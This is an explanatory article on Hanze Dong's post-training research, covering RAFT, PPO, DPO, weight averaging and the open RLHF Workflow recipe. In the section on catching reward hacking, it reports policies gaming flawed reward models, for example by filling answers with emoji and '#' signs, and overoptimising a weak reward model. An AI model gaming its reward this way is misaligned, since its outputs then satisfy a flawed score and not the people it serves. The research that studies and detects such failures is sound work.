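# Hanze Dong on reward-ranked fine-tuning and open RLHF workflows

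## Hanze Dong's career and the PPO method he set out to replace

Hanze Dong is a machine learning researcher at Microsoft who works on post-training, the stage in which developers turn a language model that continues text into one that answers people usefully. Since 2023 he and his co-authors have argued that developers can do much of this with simpler methods than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for its early assistant InstructGPT. They consider many of PPO's components unnecessary for language models and think that choosing good training samples matters more than the training algorithm.

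### Career

Dong earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics at Fudan University and a PhD in mathematics at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), where Tong Zhang supervised him. He defended his thesis on 30 November 2023, according to his homepage. He then worked as a research scientist at Salesforce AI Research before moving to Microsoft, which lists him as a senior researcher. According to his profile on the ScaleML project's site, he is also a founding member of Microsoft Research's Singapore team and managing editor of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

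Nearly all of his work is joint. Besides Zhang, his most important collaborator on alignment is Wei Xiong. Dong and Xiong share first authorship, sometimes with others, on four of the alignment papers on Dong's homepage, and Zhang is the last author of all four. Much of the rest of the list concerns sampling, which means drawing examples from a complicated probability distribution. His best-known alignment method, RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning), is also based on drawing samples and deciding which to keep. It trains a model on the best of its own answers.

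### From demonstrations to a reward model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and so to each whole response to a prompt. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule for choosing responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shifts the policy towards responses that people, or a model of their preferences, rate higher. Dong's team took as its starting point the recipe from OpenAI's InstructGPT work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this recipe in three steps.

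The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to about 13,000 prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. In the second step, the contractors ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. OpenAI used the rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. The third step used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The policy generated responses, the reward model scored them, and PPO adjusted the policy to score higher.

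People don't produce scores when they rank, so the second step needs a bridge from comparisons to numbers. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, provides one. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model expects people to choose A 73% of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people really made. If the labeller did choose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller chose B, it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and the resulting update pushes the two scores towards each other, and eventually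 past.

The probabilities here depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves every probability unchanged, so the zero point of the reward is arbitrary. PPO is more sensitive to the zero point. In the *RAFT* experiments, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) subtracted a constant from the reward (4.82 for one reward model, 14.4 for another) so that PPO would start near zero, because this tends to stabilize its training.

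The quality of the reward model depends a good deal on the first step, SFT. *Reward Modeling*, a guide from LMFlow, the software project Dong co-founded, lists results for Meta's LLaMA-13B on a public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A reward model built directly on the raw model picked the preferred response in 71.6% of test pairs. Accuracy rose to 81.8% after one pass of SFT and 84.6% after two.

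### The KL penalty

Even a good reward model, then, gets something like one pair in six wrong. Some of that error is unavoidable because people disagree: OpenAI's trained labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. But a policy that chases the score without restraint will find the places where the score is wrong, a failure known as reward hacking. The usual restraint is the KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of the starting model. PPO then maximises the average, over prompts x and the policy's own responses y, of

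r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π is the policy under training, π₀ is the fixed SFT model and β sets the weight of the charge. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the statistical distance that the second term yields on average.)

The penalty grows with the length of the response. Suppose training has made each token in a 100-token response 10% more likely than it was under the SFT model. The logarithm of the ratio is then 100 × ln 1.1, or about 9.5, so the penalty lowers the reward by about 0.95 points at β = 0.1 and by less than a tenth of a point at β = 0.01. A value of β that suits short responses may therefore be a poor choice for long ones, which is the reason Dong and colleagues give for tuning β first when they adapted someone else's PPO code.

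Ouyang and colleagues found that their PPO models got worse on some public language benchmarks despite the penalty, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. OpenAI mixed some of the original pretraining text back into the updates to counter it.

### How PPO updates the model

The reward comes only once, at the end of the response. A single score of 1.5 for a hundred tokens doesn't show which tokens earned it, so PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate at each token how much reward the response will receive. PPO compares these estimates with the actual reward to compute an advantage for each token, which is positive when the result was better than the critic's estimate and negative when it was worse. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one.

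It also limits how far a single batch of responses can move the policy. Let ρ be the probability of an output under the current policy divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that produced it, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where clip holds ρ inside the stated range. With ε = 0.2, the value Dong's team used, take an output with an advantage of 2 whose probability has already risen by half, so that ρ = 1.5. The unclipped term is 3.0 and the clipped one is 2.4. PPO keeps the smaller, and since that value no longer changes as ρ rises, nothing pushes the probability up any further. If the advantage is −2 and the probability has risen by half, the smaller term is the unclipped −3.0, and PPO remains free to correct the mistake.

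This design came from general reinforcement learning, where an agent may act thousands of times and face a new situation after each action. In InstructGPT's version, the model receives one prompt, produces one response and gets one reward, and then the episode ends. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether the critic and the clipping are worth the added complexity.

### What PPO costs

Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, a Microsoft study of PPO's memory use, count four models at minimum:

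| Model | Starts as | Weights during PPO | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Copy of the SFT model | Change | Writes the responses; the model that developers keep |
| Reference | Copy of the SFT model | Fixed | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty |
| Reward model | Network fitted to human comparisons | Fixed | Scores each response |
| Critic | Copy of the reward model | Change | Estimates the reward to come |

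The two models being trained take up most of the memory, because training a network requires far more memory than running it. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts a trainable model at 18 bytes per parameter and a frozen one at 2. PPO therefore needs 18 + 18 + 2 + 2 = 40 bytes per parameter, compared with 18 for SFT. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is about 280 GB instead of 126 GB. Direct Preference Optimization and Group Relative Policy Optimization, two later methods without a critic, need 20 bytes per parameter. These figures exclude activations, the intermediate results that a network stores during training. With activations included, Santacroce and colleagues put PPO at more than three times the memory of SFT.

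Dong and colleagues ran into this limit themselves. They had eight graphics cards with 48 GB each, and PPO on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA ran out of memory even at half precision, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a network's weights and trains small added matrices instead. They had also built a reward model on a 13-billion-parameter base that was 81.7% accurate on validation pairs, against 75.8% for a 3-billion-parameter one. PPO could not run with the larger model loaded, so they used the smaller one, which gave PPO a less accurate reward to optimise.

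Memory use has become a weaker reason to abandon PPO, though. Santacroce and colleagues put all four roles on one shared network, with one set of LoRA matrices for the policy and another for the critic. With the matrices switched off, the same network serves as the reference and reward model. This setup took 71 GB for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which fits on one 80 GB card, and it cut the time per sample from 18.75 to 6.47 seconds compared with ordinary LoRA training. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes another team's similar scheme, which keeps one base model in memory and adds the other three as LoRA attachments.

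Instability is harder to fix through engineering. In the Microsoft experiments, GPT-4 compared the outputs of five training methods. On a summarisation task, LoRA-trained PPO won 55% of its comparisons and SFT won 46%. On questions from the Stack Exchange forums, PPO won 49% and SFT won 52%, and despite several attempts the PPO model kept learning to repeat its answers. The shared-network version did not have this problem on the same data, so some of what people call PPO's instability comes from particular implementations. A small team still has to find a good implementation before it can study anything else.

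The fixes can cause problems too. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* examines a common fix, rescaling the reward by its running average and spread. It finds that this keeps the updates roughly the same size to the end of training, even though they should shrink, and that the model slowly deteriorates.

Dong's team tested twelve combinations of PPO's learning rate, KL weight and number of passes over each batch, and left most other settings at the defaults of a public library. The fastest configuration took about 8.7 hours to converge. This was a modest search for an algorithm known for being hard to tune, which limits what can be concluded from beating this baseline.

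Dong and colleagues accepted earlier findings that SFT alone, which imitates a fixed dataset, usually performs worse than PPO. They wanted a method as stable as SFT that still learned from fresh samples. A post on the forum LessWrong, *an alternative of ppo towards alignment*, presented their case to a wider public, rather loosely. It attributed PPO's computational demands and instability to its heavy reliance on backpropagation, the procedure that computes a network's updates, but SFT relies on backpropagation as well. Further down, the post made the more defensible claim that RAFT generates many responses with little computation and computes updates only for the few it keeps.

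In the replies, one commenter objected that the method seemed no less vulnerable than competing methods to inputs that fool the reward model. A moderator asked the team which sense of "alignment" they meant and whether the work was relevant to existential risk. Dong's papers use the word in a narrow technical sense, in which a model is better aligned when its outputs score higher on a measure of human preference without becoming less fluent or less varied.

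### LMFlow

The code for RAFT first became public in LMFlow, an open-source toolkit that Dong and his HKUST colleagues released in March 2023. *LMFlow* (Diao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes the toolkit as a way for people with limited hardware to adapt a public model to their own field. Dong is one of the paper's three equal first authors. The toolkit covers four stages: further training on text from a field such as medicine, training for a task such as summarisation, instruction tuning (another name for SFT), and RLHF. Other packages handled some of these stages well, but the team knew of none that combined all four.

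Most of the memory savings come from existing techniques that LMFlow offers through a common interface. LoRA reduces the number of weights trained. Gradient checkpointing discards intermediate results and recomputes them during the update, which saves memory but takes more time. DeepSpeed's ZeRO-3 splits a model's weights and training state across several GPUs, and FlashAttention avoids storing the full table of interactions between tokens.

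The paper's headline claim is that one Nvidia 3090, a gaming card, can train a 7-billion-parameter medical LLaMA "comparable to ChatGPT" in five hours. Across three medical question sets, the tuned 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.5%, up from 18.9% before tuning and slightly above ChatGPT's 55.2%. Its lead came entirely from the two sets whose training questions it was tuned on. On the third, drawn from US medical licensing exams, it scored 44.5% and ChatGPT scored 57.0%. The untuned model scored only 5.2% on PubMedQA, much worse than guessing among the three possible answers (yes, no and maybe), so part of the gain probably came from learning to answer in the expected form.

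The general-purpose results are more reliable. The team tuned LLaMA models of four sizes on public conversation data and called them Robin. On the four tests of Hugging Face's public leaderboard, the 7-billion-parameter Robin averaged 51.7, compared with 47.6 for its base LLaMA model, and the largest Robin averaged 65.2, compared with 58.3 for its base model. These gains came from SFT, without reinforcement learning.

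Diao and colleagues presented the toolkit in June 2024 at NAACL, the conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where it won the Best Demo Award (LMFlow, 2025). The organisers accepted 21 of the 48 submissions to the demonstration track (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2024). NAACL chose the winner for the system's contribution and completeness, so the award doesn't show how RAFT compares with PPO. LMFlow users can try RAFT with a single script, which by default trains GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on film reviews.

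## RAFT: fine-tuning a model on its own best answers

RAFT is supervised fine-tuning on answers that the model wrote itself. Dong and colleagues use the model's own answers because a fixed dataset covers too few of the possible responses. According to the theory of offline training, a model can match the best possible policy only if its data covers the responses that policy would give. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, so a dataset that people write in advance will miss most of them. But a model can easily generate new responses, and a reward model can pick out the good ones without further human labels.

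### How RAFT works

Each round has three steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts (2,048 in the team's experiments) and draw K responses to each from the current model.
2. Score the responses with the reward model and keep the highest-scoring one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the current model on the kept responses, then start the next round with the result.

The rounds continue until the reward levels off. With K = 32, one round generates 65,536 responses and trains on 2,048 of them.

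RAFT uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't need the recentred reward that PPO did. Scores of 1, 2 and 5 give the same winner as 10, 20 and 50, or as 101, 102 and 105. RAFT also ranks answers only against others to the same prompt, because a reward model trained on comparisons of answers to the same question gives no reliable way to compare a recipe that scores 3 with legal advice that scores 2. The team describes a variant that ranks across prompts and takes less computation, but mostly avoided it for this reason.

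The scale of the rewards affects RAFT's ranking only when the optional KL penalty is on. RAFT then ranks responses by the same penalised reward that PPO maximises, so doubling every raw reward has the same effect on the order as halving the penalty coefficient β.

RAFT needs less memory than PPO because its steps can run separately. Sampling needs only the policy, scoring needs only the reward model, and the responses can be stored on disk in between, whereas PPO has to hold four models in memory at once. A machine that can fine-tune a model can therefore usually run RAFT on it too. The samples can also come from a different model. Training GPT-Neo-2.7B on its own best answers raised its average reward from −1.23 to 0.210, while training it on the best answers of a LLaMA-7B model raised it to 0.739.

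### How much a larger K helps

If all rewards lie within a range of width B, the expected reward of the best of K responses satisfies

E[best of K] ≤ E[r] + B · √(log K / 2).

The proof uses the fact that, for any t > 0, exp(t · best) is at most the sum of the K terms exp(t · r). Hoeffding's lemma caps the average of each term at exp(t · E[r] + t²B²/8). Taking logarithms and dividing by t limits the gain to (log K)/t + tB²/8, and choosing the t that minimizes this expression gives the bound.

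Going from K = 8 to K = 32 thus quadruples the sampling but raises the upper bound on the gain by only 29%. From K = 8 upwards, the bound is too loose to be useful as a number, because it exceeds B and no gain can be larger than B. It does correctly predict that the gains flatten as K grows. In the team's experiments at a sampling temperature of 0.85 (a lower temperature gives less varied responses), final reward was 2.180 at K = 8, 2.251 at K = 16 and 2.329 at K = 32.

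The limits are clearer in an idealised case where every answer is either good or bad and the reward model can always tell which. If 20% of a model's answers to a prompt are good, the chance that eight draws include at least one good answer is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. If 1% are good, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁸, or just under 8%, and if none are good, it is zero.

In the middle case, if the model could imitate its selected answers perfectly, repeating the procedure would raise the 1% to 8% after one round, 47% after two and 99% after three. Three rounds of best-of-8 would match one round of best-of-512, using 24 draws instead of 512. Real fine-tuning is much less exact, but this is why Dong and colleagues iterate rather than choose a very large K. The model that starts at zero stays there unless something it learns from other prompts carries over.

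Best-of-K selection is also closer to PPO's objective than it looks, because it maximises a reshaped reward under a KL penalty, as Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) show in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*. Let F be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. Selection multiplies that answer's probability by a factor proportional to F^(K−1). With K = 8, the factor for an answer at the 90th percentile is 61 times the factor for one at the median, whatever their raw scores. The implicit penalty keeps each round's policy close to the model that produced the samples. That model changes each round, so over a long run nothing keeps the policy near the original SFT model unless developers add the explicit penalty.

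### The comparison with PPO

The main test used LLaMA-7B and HH-RLHF, a public set of about 112,000 pairs of dialogue responses in which people had marked the more helpful or harmless one. The team first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses, then trained it further with either RAFT or PPO, using the same reward model for both. These are the results on 4,608 held-out prompts, with RAFT sampling at temperature 1.0. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the responses that people preferred, so lower is better.

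| Model | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.772 | 3.781 |
| PPO, β = 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 |
| PPO, β = 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 2.143 | 3.921 |
| RAFT, K = 32 | 2.294 | 4.031 |

The paper's main comparison is between RAFT at K = 32 and PPO at β = 0.1, and RAFT did better on both measures. RAFT was also faster, taking 5 hours at K = 8 and about 7 at K = 32, while the fastest PPO configuration took 8.7.

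A good part of RAFT's reward advantage over PPO comes from the choice of β and K, since PPO with the weaker KL penalty slightly beat RAFT at K = 8. But PPO's perplexity was clearly worse in that comparison, so RAFT still offered the better trade-off between reward and perplexity. This advantage holds only for large changes to the model. Dong and colleagues found RAFT ahead once the reward passed about 1.85, and they concede that PPO may do better when developers want only a slight modification.

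Both methods were also trained to maximise the score that the table reports. As a separate check, the team had seven people and GPT-4 compare answers to 100 prompts. Against PPO at β = 0.1, people preferred RAFT at K = 32 in 66 cases and PPO in 14, with 20 ties. GPT-4 favoured RAFT by 65 to 32, with 3 ties. Against PPO at β = 0.05, GPT-4 favoured RAFT by 69 to 28, but people preferred it by only 44 to 32, with 24 ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 44 to 32 would occur about one time in five, leaving out the ties. RAFT's answers were also about 22% longer than those of PPO at β = 0.1, which may have influenced the judges.

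The two methods also trained different weights. PPO used LoRA, while RAFT updated the whole model. LoRA may have helped PPO. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, a later study by much of the same group, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) report that PPO models tended to collapse before reaching their best reward when training updated all their weights, and that they could train for longer with LoRA.

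*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), an independent study from Cohere, used GPT-4 to compare each method's outputs with reference responses. On HH-RLHF with LLaMA-7B, RAFT at K = 4 won 63.3% of the time and PPO only 32.0%. But PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 62.4 for RAFT, so that PPO run looks like a failure rather than a fair comparison. On a summarisation task with Pythia-6.9B, RAFT's lead was more believable, at 73.2% to 67.6%.

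The Cohere experiments also count against RAFT's central choice to learn only from the best response. Ahmadian and colleagues tested RLOO (Reinforce Leave-One-Out), which trains on every response and weights each one by its reward minus the average reward of the others. If two responses score 3 and 1, their weights are +2 and −2, so training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. At equal K, RLOO beat RAFT in all six comparisons, by between 0.8 and 9.9 percentage points. With two samples per prompt, it matched or exceeded RAFT's reward with four.

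Dong and colleagues also suggested that ranking makes RAFT robust to noisy rewards. In their test, random noise slowed PPO and lowered its true reward, while RAFT at K = 32 barely changed. Ahmadian and colleagues added heavier noise and found that RAFT suffered more than RLOO. A wrong ranking is harmful to a method that keeps only one response. RAFT may well tolerate noise better than PPO, but ranking alone can't explain why.

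RAFT needs only samples and a score, so it also works on image generators. Stable Diffusion 1.5 struggles to produce images of 256 × 256 pixels. RAFT raised its average aesthetic score, assigned by an automatic judge, from 4.63 to 6.14 in 8.4 minutes on one graphics card. DDPO, a reinforcement learning method designed for such models, took 415 minutes to reach similar scores. Here too, the reported score was the reward used in training.

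### Catching reward hacking

Another advantage of RAFT, according to Dong and colleagues, is that developers can read what the model is about to learn, because the training data for each round is a list of responses. PPO has no equivalent stage. In an early version of the experiment, the reward model wrongly gave higher scores to responses containing emoji and the # sign, and the policy soon used both throughout its answers. The researchers noticed that the kept responses were rapidly becoming less diverse, and then cleaned or deleted the affected samples before training.

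This helps with errors that have visible effects, but it does less to address the LessWrong commenter's worry that a reward model's errors might be arbitrarily large on inputs nobody has sampled.

The paper's appendix partly supports the commenter. The team trained policies against a weak reward model built on GPT-2 and used the stronger 3-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for real preferences. With both RAFT and PPO, the stronger model's score rose at first and then fell, while the weak model's score kept climbing or levelled off. RAFT reached a higher peak than PPO but then lost much of the gain. The decline was much milder with a better reward model, built on GPT-Neo-1.3B. The team recommends stopping training early.

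These results are also relevant to the LessWrong moderator's question about the word "alignment". A higher reward aligns a model with people only to the extent that the reward model is accurate, and RAFT doesn't improve the reward model's accuracy.

### The alignment tax

In the RAFT experiments, perplexity rose only slightly, and measures of diversity held steady. The team took this as a sign that RAFT avoids much of the alignment tax. But they measured perplexity on HH-RLHF responses, the same kind of text they had used for SFT, so the test could miss losses in other abilities, such as French.

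Lin and colleagues found something close to that. Dong was eleventh of the study's seventeen authors, and Xiong was one of four equal first authors. The team fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations, then ran RAFT-style training on HH-RLHF with K = 32. During this training, they tested the model on reading comprehension, common-sense questions and French-to-English translation. Reading comprehension and translation got worse as the reward rose. Common-sense performance improved at first and then fell.

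The model was smaller than the one in the RAFT paper, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. But stable perplexity on dialogue is weak evidence that a model has kept its other abilities, and this model lost more of them as RAFT-style training raised its reward.

The team tried the obvious remedies: stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, using LoRA, and training the model to stay close to its old predictions. All of them reduced the tax, and all of them gave up some reward. The best trade-off came from something simpler, which is to average the model's weights from before and after training:

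θ_avg = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ,

where θ₀ holds the weights before RLHF, θ the weights after it, and α lies between 0 and 1. A weight that training moved from 0.50 to 0.60 becomes 0.55 at α = 0.5. This takes no further training, and developers can try many values of α on a finished model.

Averaging also limited forgetting better than PPO's KL penalty did. Replay, which mixes pretraining text back into the updates as OpenAI did, did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much replayed text as alignment data. Lin and colleagues suggest that any sample of a 1.2-trillion-token corpus small enough to be practical will leave some abilities underrepresented.

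### Why averaging may work

Lin and colleagues offer an explanation of why averaging two networks can work, based on a much simpler model, a classifier that relies on n weak features, each of which sometimes fails. If two such classifiers handle similar tasks and share n₀ of their features, their average performs like a single classifier with 2n²/(n + n₀) features. With n = 20, that is 40 features if they share none, about 27 if they share 10, and 20 if they share all of them, in which case averaging gains nothing. It also gains nothing if the tasks have nothing in common.

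The team reasoned by analogy that averaging should help most in a language model's early layers. Those layers handle basic matters, such as representing words, that are useful for both translation and polite conversation. To test this, the researchers split OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, and the same happened with models trained by PPO and DPO. These results are decent support for the prediction, although the theory covers only a one-layer classifier.

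It also suggested giving each block its own α, a method called Heterogeneous Model Averaging (HMA). HMA fixes the mean of the three ratios and looks for the combination with the highest reward. To avoid another round of reinforcement learning, the researchers collected about 2,000 high-reward responses from the trained model and chose the ratios that made those responses most likely. HMA improved on plain averaging across RAFT-style training, PPO and DPO. Six or nine blocks worked slightly less well than three, probably because the extra freedom let the ratios overfit the reward.

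The published numbers are for two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr models, which other developers had trained with DPO. The win rate is against GPT-4's answers, with GPT-4 as judge.

| Model | Win rate | Reading (F1) | Common sense | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34% | 36.55 |
| with HMA | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55% | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3% | 38.09 |
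| with HMA | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4% | 38.71 |

Every figure improves, but most of the gains are small. The comparison also leaves out the models' scores before alignment, so it doesn't show how much of the tax HMA recovered. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that HMA doesn't remove the tax completely.

They recommend α = 0.2 and report that it does not reduce alignment performance. This is surprising because, under the formula above, that value would move the model only a fifth of the way from its old weights to its new ones. They may have meant a weight of 0.2 on the older model.

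### Later work on merging

Developers now often use this kind of averaging, called merging, to recover lost skills, although *Model Merging* (2026), an overview of the field, describes this use as less systematically studied than others. In *Thomson* (2026), a project to adapt finished models to new domains, further training on domain text made the model lose some of its abilities. Post-training alone did not restore them, so the developers had to merge the model with its earlier checkpoint. When the domain training was strong enough, the merged model did better on both domain and general tests than one that had skipped that training.

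*CapTrack* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on legal material and tried several ways of merging the result with the original model. With every method, keeping more of the old abilities meant losing some of the legal ones.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that post-training made models badly overconfident, a problem Lin and colleagues had not measured. For Gemma-3-12B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a hard knowledge test rose from 0.02 to 0.53, while accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. Merging the base model with the post-trained one narrowed this gap. For the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, the best merge also scored over four points higher in accuracy than the post-trained version. But toxicity increased as the weights moved back towards the base model, so Hu and colleagues advise developers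 to repeat their safety tests on any merged model before using it.

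## Repeated preference training and the open RLHF Workflow

RAFT discards every response except the best one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from pairs of responses, so it also uses the worse one. It needs no critic or separate reward model, and it trains on a fixed set of comparisons much as SFT trains on a fixed set of answers. Dong and his co-authors value this simplicity but think the fixed dataset is a weakness. Their second main position is that developers should keep DPO's training method but supply it with new comparisons between responses that the model generates as it changes.

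### How DPO works

DPO starts from the same objective as PPO, the reward minus a KL penalty. If the policy could take any form at all, the best one would be

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.1, a response that scores 0.1 higher than another becomes about 2.7 times as likely, relative to it, as it was under the starting model. A lead of a full point multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

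Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting the policy under training, π, in place of π* gives a loss for each pair of a preferred response y₁ and a rejected one y₂:

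−log σ( β log( π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x) ) ).

This is the InstructGPT reward model's loss, with the policy's own probabilities in place of the reward scores. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss at β = 0.1 falls to 0.626.

The loss would fall by the same amount if the preferred response became half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. Both would then have lost probability to responses outside the pair, and the loss does not determine which ones gain it. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) makes the related point that DPO has no theoretical guarantee that a lower loss means a higher expected reward.

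### Why a fixed dataset falls short

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that more data from the same source doesn't solve this problem. (Xiong, Dong and Chenlu Ye are equal first authors.) With unlimited comparisons, DPO learns the right ratio between any two responses that the data source can produce, but nothing about other responses.

Suppose the best policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the dataset compares only A and B. DPO trains the policy to make A twice as likely as B. A policy with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 also meets that condition, although it usually answers with C. This coverage problem also motivated RAFT.

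Training worsens the problem of learning from a fixed set of comparisons by moving the model far from its starting point. Xiong and colleagues cite Anthropic's early RLHF work, in which the KL divergence from the starting model exceeded 25. At a divergence of 25, a typical response from the trained model is about 70 billion times as likely as it was under the original. PPO has a similar problem because its reward model also learned from a fixed set of comparisons.

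### One policy to exploit, another to explore

*Iterative Preference Learning* addresses this problem by collecting comparisons in rounds, with two policies. The main policy is the best one according to all the comparisons so far, under the usual KL penalty. The second policy, called the enhancer, is chosen to produce responses whose value relative to the main policy's is most uncertain. People then compare a response from each, and the results go into the data for the next round.

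The theory makes "uncertain" precise by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. If past pairs differed in length but never in politeness, the data provide a lot of information about the weight on length but none about the weight on politeness. The enhancer would then propose a response that differs from the main policy's in politeness. It can't move too far from the main policy, because its KL divergence from that policy, multiplied by β, can't exceed the uncertainty it is exploring.

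Xiong and colleagues prove that, after roughly d log d rounds, at least one of the main policies is very likely to be within about ε of the best possible penalised reward. Ignoring logarithms and a factor for the scale of the rewards, the number of comparisons grows as d²/ε², so halving the permitted error takes four times as many. The result holds even if the initial dataset is poor or empty.

The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. Besides the weighted sum, it requires that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that developers can find the exact best policy for a given reward. Developers must also be able to calculate the uncertainty, but the team acknowledges that no formula for it exists for neural networks. With only 100 features, the theorem requires about 650 rounds. It is a good reason to collect new comparisons, but it doesn't predict how well a real language model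 will do after three rounds.

### The controlled experiment

The team's main experiment used Open-LLaMA-3B and prompts from HH-RLHF. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, labeled the comparisons in place of people. Offline DPO used 77,000 fixed comparisons. The new method used 25,000 of those and then 52,000 new ones over three rounds, so both methods used the same number of labels.

The experiment also included Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO), which trains a reward model on the fixed comparisons, uses it to pick samples that resemble the best policy's, and runs DPO on those. RSO rejects most of its samples, accepting only about one in 22,000 if β = 0.1 and the best response scores one point above a typical one. Xiong and colleagues built a multi-step version that approaches the target through a series of milder targets. In this example, eleven steps would raise the acceptance rate to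 about 40% per step.

| Method | New labels from UltraRM-13B during training | Reward on HH-RLHF | Reward on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| Offline DPO | No | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| RSO | No | 2.25 | 1.89 |
| Multi-step RSO | No | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| DPO with new comparisons | Yes | 2.67 | 2.46 |

Fresh comparisons clearly helped. The offline baseline was strong, since the team used UltraRM-13B to pick its best checkpoint. But UltraRM-13B also labelled the data and scored the results, so the rewards measure how well each method matched that model's preferences, including its errors. As a partial check, GPT-4 compared the new method with offline DPO on 100 HH-RLHF prompts, and the new method won 42, lost 13 and tied 45. The evidence is less clear on unfamiliar prompts. The paper reports a score of 59% (counting ties as half a win), but its counts of 25 wins, 21 losses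 and 54 ties come to 52%.

Multi-step RSO used no new labels from UltraRM-13B, only those of a reward model trained on the original 77,000 comparisons, but it still achieved 0.44 of the 0.52-point gain over offline DPO. Its answers were no longer than offline DPO's. Most of the benefit in this experiment seems to come from training on samples closer to what the model will generate, rather than from new UltraRM-13B labels. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a reward model generalises better than a policy trained on the same comparisons. They still consider new human feedback the better choice, because a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data.

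This experiment also left out the enhancer and used the starting model as the second policy, which the theory allows when the initial dataset is already varied.

### The RLHF Workflow recipe

Most open-source teams can't afford to pay people for new comparisons every week. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced the human raters with a reward model and published the whole process. The first four authors are core contributors, listed in random order. According to the paper's credit statement, Dong first showed that repeated DPO could reach state-of-the-art results and delivered the final reward model, while Xiong started and organised the project.

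The team first fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-3-8B base model on public instruction data. They trained the reward model on ten public datasets containing about 849,000 comparisons. GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 supplied the preferences for about two thirds of these, so the reward model learned from OpenAI models' judgments at least as much as from people's. The team initialized the reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's finished assistant, because it was the only checkpoint available early in the project. The recipe therefore uses open data but also benefits from Meta's private post-training.

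Three rounds followed, each with 20,000 new prompts:

1. Draw K responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Score them with the reward model, and pair the best with the worst. Drop the pair if the two are identical.
3. Run DPO for two passes over all the pairs collected so far, with β = 0.1 and the original SFT model as the reference.

The published sources give different values for K. The paper's description of the training gives 8, or 160,000 responses per round, but 16 appears in the caption of a plot about length. The example commands in RLHFlow's code release, *Online RLHF* (2024), use 4.

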